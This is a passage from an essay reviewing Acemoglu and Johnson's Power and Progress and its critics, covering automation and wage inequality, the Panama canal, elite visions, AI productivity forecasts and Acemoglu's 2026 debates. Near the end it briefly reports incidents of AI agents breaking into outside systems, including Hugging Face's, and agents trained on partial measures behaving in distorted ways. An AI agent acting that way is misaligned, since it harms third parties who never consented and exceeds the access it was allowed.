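The broader charge rests on research into wage inequality. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo divided workers into 500 groups by characteristics such as education, age and sex, and measured how far each group specialised in routine tasks in industries that automated quickly. They attribute 50 to 70 percent of the change in the American wage structure since 1980 to relative wage losses among the groups that specialised most in those tasks.

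The same economists later studied which workers firms choose to replace. Dizikes (2026) reports in *Study: Firms often use automation to control certain workers' wages* that automation accounts for 52 percent of the growth in income inequality between 1980 and 2016. About 10 percentage points of this come from firms replacing people who earned more than similar workers elsewhere.

Such automation can be both profitable and wasteful. If a worker earns $30 an hour in a job that a machine could do for $27, the firm saves $3 an hour by using the machine. But if the worker could earn and produce only $20 an hour elsewhere, the economy spends $27 to free labour worth $20 and is $7 worse off. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that this kind of targeting cancelled 60 to 90 percent of the productivity gains from automation. That helps explain why automation added so little to growth, though not why other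 sources of growth weakened.

Comparisons between groups show which workers lost ground relative to others, but they cannot show whether automation made workers as a whole poorer. Smith is right that nobody has settled its overall effect on wages. Inequality has also stopped rising on some measures. Bivens and Zipperer find that the pay gap between graduates and non-graduates has not grown since 2010, and young workers without degrees made large gains in the tight labour market of 2021–2023.

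### Were other technologies available?

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that companies could have chosen better technologies from a "menu". Smith, in Noahpinion, writes that the book contains no example of a union or government pushing a company towards a different technology to benefit workers. Training agreements helped workers catch up with machines that were coming anyway. Sarewitz doubts that anyone can really choose technologies at the scale that affects wages, because they emerge from a mix of institutions, interests and beliefs that nobody controls.

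Of the cases Acemoglu describes elsewhere, General Motors comes closest to what Smith asks for, because the union had some influence on the equipment the company installed. The longshoremen changed how ports organised work around the container, but not the container itself. Taxes can also influence which machines firms buy. Equitable Growth's *Exploring the impact of automation and new technologies* describes Acemoglu and Restrepo's argument that the United States encourages excessive automation by taxing equipment and software much less than labour. These examples make it plausible that unions and governments can affect which technologies firms adopt, but none shows a union or government changing what engineers invented in order to help workers.

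In chapter 8, Acemoglu and Johnson cite Japan as evidence that companies had a choice, because Japanese carmakers combined automation with new tasks and, unlike American ones, did not cut their workforces. Smith answers that manufacturing wages in Japan have fallen since the early 1990s. Falling wages are a poor test of what carmakers did, because the whole Japanese economy stagnated in those years. But they do suggest that useful jobs are not enough to raise pay when the rest of the economy is weak.

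### Technology or power?

Seabright complains that Acemoglu and Johnson waver over what causes wages to rise. They write that "technological change is never enough by itself to raise wages", but forty pages later they attribute workers' success in the 1950s and 1960s to technologies that "created as many opportunities for workers as the ones they displaced". A reader can reconcile the passages, since Acemoglu and Johnson argue that both technology and power are necessary. But they do not estimate how much each contributed, and the labour-share calculation cannot separate the two effects.

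Bivens and Zipperer, of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labour movement, blame power almost entirely, arguing that policymakers let unions decline, let the minimum wage lose value and tolerated high unemployment. If technology were the cause, they reason, workers should have done worst when it advanced fastest. Yet productivity grew faster in the postwar decades of shared prosperity than it has since. In the late 1990s the internet spread, productivity growth picked up, and most workers' wages rose because unemployment was low. Employment also shifted between occupations about half as fast after 2000 as between 1940 and 1980, which is hard to reconcile with a wave of displacement.

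Their argument is stronger against the idea that computers simply favour graduates than against Acemoglu and Johnson. So-so automation would produce slow productivity growth, and slower movement between occupations could also mean that fewer new kinds of work are appearing. Bivens and Zipperer cite a study by Autor and Salomons (2018), which Acemoglu and Restrepo also cite for a different purpose. The study found that higher productivity in one industry slightly reduces employment there but raises total employment. It also found that technological progress was associated with a falling labour share after 1980 but not before.

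International comparisons support Bivens and Zipperer. Since 2000, the employment rate of people who finished high school but have no degree has fallen sharply in the United States but risen in Germany and Britain, even though all three countries had access to the same technology.

City Journal's reviewer rejects the idea of a contest between workers and employers, arguing that workers compete with other workers and miss out on better pay because someone else is willing to do the job for less. Bivens and Zipperer answer this kind of argument with research by the economist Alan Manning. Changing jobs means searching, rearranging childcare and perhaps switching health insurance, so an employer can underpay people without losing them all. That gives unions and minimum wages room to raise pay without destroying jobs.

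Technology can add to an employer's power. American haulage companies use electronic monitors in lorries to avoid paying drivers for time when the cargo is not moving. Bivens and Zipperer point out that the same device could also prove how long a driver had waited, unpaid, at a port. They suspect that the strong truckers' union of the 1950s would have refused it. Acemoglu and Johnson would agree with them about the monitors but disagree about automation. The 2026 study suggests that power and technology are hard to separate in that case, because better pay encourages employers to automate. Acemoglu calls this a "Catch 22" for unions that ask only for higher wages.

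In *Can Massive Technological Progress Hurt Workers?*, a review in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, Scott Morton (2024) summarises Acemoglu and Johnson as arguing that governance, rather than competition, determines whether technology benefits society. The economist Dean Baker, reviewing the book for CEPR, a Washington think tank, thinks they do not take this argument far enough. He says they treat rising inequality as the natural result of markets and technology, when the rich have written the rules in their own favour. He argues that Bill Gates owes his fortune to copyright law, and that Moderna's billionaires owe theirs to the government, which paid for a vaccine and then gave the company a monopoly on it. He adds that trade exposed American factory workers to competition from people on much lower wages, while professional rules protected doctors from online rivals in India.

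Patents and copyright explain fortunes at the very top better than they explain why a clerk or machinist fell behind. Baker's point about trade does apply to the machinist, and trade policy was a choice that did not depend on which machines anyone invented.

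## How elites' visions steer technology, from canals to AI

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that cost alone rarely decides which technologies people build. Inventors and investors also follow a "vision", the book's word for a shared idea of what technology is for and how it should be used. Chapter 2 illustrates this with Ferdinand de Lesseps, who built the Suez Canal and then tried to build another in Panama.

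### Suez and Panama

De Lesseps was a former French diplomat with no training in engineering. In 1854 he persuaded Said, the ruler of Egypt, to let him cut a canal from the Mediterranean to the Red Sea. It would run at sea level, with no locks to slow ships. Egypt conscripted peasants for the early work, around 20,000 at a time, and they dug largely with hand tools. When Said's successor ended the forced labour, the company turned to steam dredgers, which did most of the digging. The canal opened in 1869 and made its patient shareholders rich.

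Ten years later de Lesseps was one of the most famous men in France. In May 1879 he presided over an international congress in Paris to choose a canal route across Central America. He wanted another sea-level canal, this time in Panama. Delegates who knew the region warned him that Panama was nothing like Suez. The route crossed hills about 100 metres high, and the Chagres river could rise several metres in a day. Disease had killed thousands of the men who built a railway there in the 1850s. Adolphe Godin de Lépinay, a French engineer who had worked in the tropics, proposed damming the rivers to make a high lake and lifting ships to it through locks. He voted against the sea-level plan because he did not want needless deaths on his conscience. Only seven other delegates voted no, though many abstained or stayed away.

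De Lesseps first saw Panama that winter, in the dry season, and afterwards cut his own technical commission's cost estimate by about a fifth. Once digging began, the hillsides kept sliding into the cutting. An estimated 22,000 people died, many of them labourers from the Caribbean, mostly of yellow fever and malaria. De Lesseps accepted locks only in 1887, when the money was running out. The company collapsed little more than a year later, and some 800,000 investors, many of them small savers, lost most of their money. The company had paid newspapers and members of parliament for their support. The United States took over the works in 1904 and ten years later opened a canal with locks and an artificial lake, much as Godin de Lépinay had proposed.

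Acemoglu and Johnson take the case to show that someone whose vision has worked once can overlook contrary evidence and the people the vision leaves out. His experience at Suez led de Lesseps to expect that the right machines would turn up when he needed them. The conscripted peasants had no say in whether Suez was judged a success.

De Lesseps's prestige explains only part of the French failure in Panama. Nobody in the 1880s knew that mosquitoes carried malaria and yellow fever. In 1906, after the French disaster, most of the engineers advising the American government still recommended a sea-level canal, and the Senate chose locks by 36 votes to 31. The sea-level plan evidently also appealed to people who had not succeeded at Suez. De Lesseps's fame better explains how he raised so much money and why he could hold to the plan for so long.

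Smith objects in Noahpinion that Acemoglu and Johnson call the project a "colossal failure" without mentioning that the canal has made Panamanians much richer than their Central American neighbours. He attributes the cruelty to how the companies built the canal, and thinks the technology itself brought widespread benefits. But it was the American canal that enriched Panama, and for decades Panama received little from it. The 1903 treaty gave the country $250,000 a year while the United States ran the canal. Panama took full control only at the end of 1999, after long protests and a new treaty. Smith is right that the book omits an important part of the story, but that part fits the book's argument fairly well, because the division of the proceeds changed even though the locks stayed much the same.

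### How status becomes influence

Chapters 1 and 3 explain how elites get their visions adopted. People with wealth, office or a record of success get into the meetings where decisions are made and can influence which options others consider, as de Lesseps did by chairing the congress. They are also more likely to be believed. Acemoglu and Johnson write that an idea spreads more easily if it is simple, has a good story behind it and comes from people with the right social status, and they mention the finance and law professors who lent their standing to Wall Street. If a project succeeds, or merely looks successful, its backers gain more status and find the next audience easier to convince.

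Unions, voters and rival experts with influence of their own can break this loop by raising facts and interests that the people in charge would otherwise miss. Labourers and small investors had nobody to speak for them in Paris in 1879, but in Washington in 1906 supporters of a canal with locks could take their case to an elected legislature that had no obligation to de Lesseps.

The book's other early example is the panopticon, a prison design that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham proposed in 1791. An inspector at the centre could watch any inmate without the inmate knowing when. Bentham also recommended it for factories and schools, and he expected its efficiency to benefit society. Acemoglu and Johnson point out that he gave little thought to what the people being watched would lose.

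The political scientist Henry Farrell defends the book in *Dr. Pangloss's Panopticon* (2024) and argues that machine learning makes this kind of surveillance much cheaper. Smith replies in *The poverty of anti-tech thought* (August 2026), where he concedes that he has never thought systematically about surveillance. He also says the book gives digital surveillance only three pages, all about monitoring workers. That overlooks chapter 10, which covers surveillance and censorship by governments, including China's.

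### Is persuasion a form of power?

Acemoglu and Johnson define power broadly, as the capacity of a person or group to get what they want, whether or not they state their aims. In their example, two people want the same loaf of bread, and the one with more power gets it. Smith calls this a tautology, because whoever gets the loaf must have had more power, so no outcome could count against the theory.

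Smith is right about the definition. Power can explain an outcome only if an observer could identify it before knowing the outcome. De Lesseps's power meets that test, because his fame and his position as chair were visible before anyone voted. Farrell defends the book along these lines, saying that some kinds of people are systematically more likely to get a hearing. Smith accepts that a position that lets someone drown out other voices is a form of power, but he rejects counting the appeal of an idea itself, because then any blogger who convinces a reader would have exercised power. Acemoglu and Johnson do count it, and admit that "quite a bit of this process is random". Their argument about technology does not need that part of the definition and would be clearer without it.

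Smith's other complaint is that winning a peaceful contest of ideas should not be classed with slavery and feudalism. The remedies do differ, since a serf needs the right to leave and a public that hears only one side needs to hear other voices. But the people who are persuaded are often not the people who are harmed. The delegates in Paris could vote against de Lesseps, but the men who later died digging the canal had no vote. Smith also suspects that the definition is meant to discredit consumer choice, as if people bought iPhones only because someone had tricked them. His objection is fair for iPhones, but it doesn't apply to the software that monitors a delivery driver, because the employer chose it.

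### The vision behind AI

In chapter 9, Acemoglu and Johnson argue that since Alan Turing's work in the mid-twentieth century, AI researchers have pursued the wrong goal of building machines that match people at what people already do. They would prefer "machine usefulness", or tools that extend human abilities. They predict that employers who use AI to copy people will mostly get so-so automation, because "humans are good at most of what they do" and much of their skill is tacit and tied to a particular setting. They also expect AI to strengthen surveillance at work. Acemoglu has since become blunter about the companies. Fortune (2026) reports his view that the largest AI firms fit the "extractive" mould almost perfectly, with concentrated ownership, influence over their regulators and a business built on taking people's data and attention.

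Chapter 11 uses renewable energy as its model for redirecting technology. Campaigners changed public opinion, governments subsidised solar and wind power, and engineers made both far cheaper. For digital technology, Acemoglu and Johnson propose subsidies for tools that assist workers, stronger worker organisations, and a tax on digital advertising to weaken businesses that depend on collecting data and holding users' attention. They also want to reduce the tax advantage of machines over labour. Conversable Economist (2026) notes that American corporate tax also favours spending on machinery over spending on workers' training.

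Unlike carbon emissions, an invention's effect on workers is not easy to measure. Acemoglu and Johnson concede this, and call taxes on automation impractical for now. Their test is whether a technology raises labour's share of value added. Smith replies that nobody can know that before the technology exists. Leading experts expected AI to replace radiologists within a few years, but demand for radiologists grew. Smith would rather raise the labour share directly, through bargaining across whole industries or wage subsidies paid for by taxes on capital. These would reward any firm that found a profitable way to employ more people, without officials having to guess which inventions to support.

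Smith's objection is very strong against subsidies for research, where the labour share is unknowable. It is weaker against a subsidy for a specific tool, such as software that shows a teacher which pupils are struggling, since an official can at least see whom the tool is meant to help. His own proposal, a wage subsidy, also partly supports the book's argument, because it can change what firms invent only if they have some choice in the matter.

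### How large are the gains?

In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?* (2023), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, shares the book's worries about power but disputes its forecast. He argues that firms adopt AI only where the gain is large, because they have to reorganise much of their work to use it. He cites programmers whose productivity rose by as much as 50 percent with an AI assistant. Acemoglu and Johnson use radiologists to show that people still matter. Gans answers that hospitals kept the radiologists on, which short-sighted employers would not have done.

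The argument shows why a firm would not bother with AI for a trivial saving, but the economy may gain less than the firm does. Acemoglu and Restrepo's work on the replacement of well-paid workers suggests that a company can save a good deal while total output hardly changes.

In 2024 Acemoglu published a forecast of the overall gain from AI in total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula and got a result ten times as large. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out their inputs, which the formula multiplies together.

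| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of value added in exposed tasks | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

The largest disagreement is about how many tasks AI can affect. Replacing Acemoglu's figure with 60 percent and changing nothing else would triple his forecast to 2 percent. Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three colleagues used a similar formula in a 2026 study on the website of the AI company Anthropic. Their scenarios give gains of 0.7, 3.1 and 13.4 percent over just six years, to 2030.

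Acemoglu's inputs reflect the AI of 2023. His cost saving comes from early experiments with chatbots, and his estimate of what is profitable to automate comes from research on computer vision. His formula also takes the list of tasks as given, so it leaves out new products and faster scientific research, omissions that matter more as AI models improve.

### Acemoglu's position in 2026

In July 2026 Acemoglu published an essay, "Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right", in the first issue of *The Humanist Review of AI*. Microsoft AI funds this new quarterly, according to The Library Project's *The Humanist Review of AI, Issue 01* (2026). A Chinese translation appeared as Huxiu's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026). Acemoglu recalls his estimate that AI would take over no more than 5 percent of human work within ten years. He expected AI to become able to automate simple office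 and cognitive tasks, which make up about 20 percent of the work in the American economy, and firms to automate about a quarter of that work.

He admits that the models have since improved much faster than he expected. His case now rests on how slowly firms put inventions to use. New York and London had central power stations by 1881, yet in the 1920s only about half of factories and homes used electricity. He also cites Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program he began using in 1997, when he injured both arms by typing. It was already about 95 percent accurate then, but its maker was sold to a company that went bankrupt within months, and later owners concentrated on hospitals and businesses. He says dictation on an ordinary computer is only slightly better today than in 2000.

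The dictation story shows that a good technology can fail to reach people, though corporate fraud is an unusual reason. Acemoglu's account of programming is more outdated. He writes that AI succeeds at coding mostly in tidy laboratory conditions, and that engineers at real firms spend much of their time fixing the results. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, now often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more.

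He has better support for his claim that several studies have found no significant productivity gain at most firms that adopted AI. Evidence on jobs is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found from American payroll records that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by more than a tenth relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found practically no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. Both studies cover weaker models than those now in use, so they are weak evidence of what today's agents will do.

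Acemoglu also signed "We Must Act Now", a statement by thousands of economists and AI researchers. In *Pourquoi nous devons cesser de parler d’intelligence artificielle générale*, an essay published in French, Acemoglu (2026) warns that machines able to match people at most valuable work would displace labour on an unprecedented scale. This warning seems at odds with his 5 percent estimate, but the two are compatible if the estimate describes what he expects within ten years and the warning describes what AI companies are trying to build. The estimate becomes less reliable, however, the faster the models improve.

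### The Economist's attack

In August 2026 The Economist published a long article that called Acemoglu "oddly unconvincing" and questioned his forecast for AI, his work on institutions and *Power and Progress*. In a passage that the blog someunpleasant quotes, the magazine complained that the book reduces ten centuries of invention to "elite capture and unintended consequences" and plays down how much richer technology has made the average person.

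The complaint about emphasis is fair, although Acemoglu and Johnson do accept that living standards have risen enormously. Their treatment of fertiliser is the hardest to defend. The prologue lists Fritz Haber's artificial fertilisers among inventions that brought "nothing like shared prosperity", because Haber went on to develop chemical weapons. Smith points out that these fertilisers feed about half of the people alive, according to common estimates. The cotton gin is a much better example, because it made slavery in the American South more profitable.

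Acemoglu called The Economist's article a "hit piece". Il Post's *L'“Economist” contro l'economista più popolare al mondo* (2026) describes his published letter, which accused the magazine of bad faith and mocked its reliance on anonymous economists who supposedly speak their minds after a few drinks. But he conceded that his 2024 forecast had missed "agentic AI", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nobel laureate Acemoğlu calls The Economist critique ‘hit piece’*. Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026) sided with him against the magazine but found his proposed remedies too vague.

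Smith also accused Acemoglu of inconsistency. In a 2026 paper, Acemoglu and three co-authors find that wages grew faster in places with lower birth rates, and argue that scarce labour led firms there to adopt labour-saving technology. Smith asks how automation can raise wages in those places and lower them everywhere else. The reply from the task model is that machines do more for wages where labour is scarce, as Acemoglu and Restrepo argued about nineteenth-century America. But if that is right, warnings about automation should be limited to places where labour is plentiful.

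### Who should decide

*The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026) collects a series of questions about AI that Acemoglu posted on Twitter in October 2026, along with Gans's replies. Acemoglu posted them after a run of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He thinks such agents are "distorted" rather than superintelligent. Developers train them to score well on measures that capture only part of what people want, and he expects them to malfunction more as people demand more of them. He would confine AI to safe uses and handle it more like a dangerous pathogen than an everyday tool.

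Gans replies that a system can be both superintelligent and distorted, which is what AI safety researchers have long feared. He agrees that the people who train a model build their preferences into it, often without the public noticing. But he thinks restrictions on AI would stop most experiments and leave the rest to a few large organisations. He would deal with harms as they appear, as societies do with people.

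His point about concentration should trouble Acemoglu, whose book objects to small groups making these choices. But waiting for harm to appear has a similar flaw, because the harm can fall on people who never agreed to the experiment, as it did at Hugging Face. Acemoglu answers that democratic institutions should choose AI's direction if it will change society as much as its makers say, but he has not explained how voters would make such a technical choice.

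More capable AI makes the book's forecast of so-so automation less likely, but larger productivity gains may not reach workers. In the simple task model with a fixed stock of capital, further automation raises wages only if machines have a large enough cost advantage over workers. The advantage needed is about 5.3 times when machines do 40 percent of tasks and about 148 times when they do 80 percent. If machines could do every task as well as people, no worker could earn more than it costs to run a machine that does the same work. Output might be enormous, but most people's share of it would depend on who owned the machines and how governments taxed the owners.
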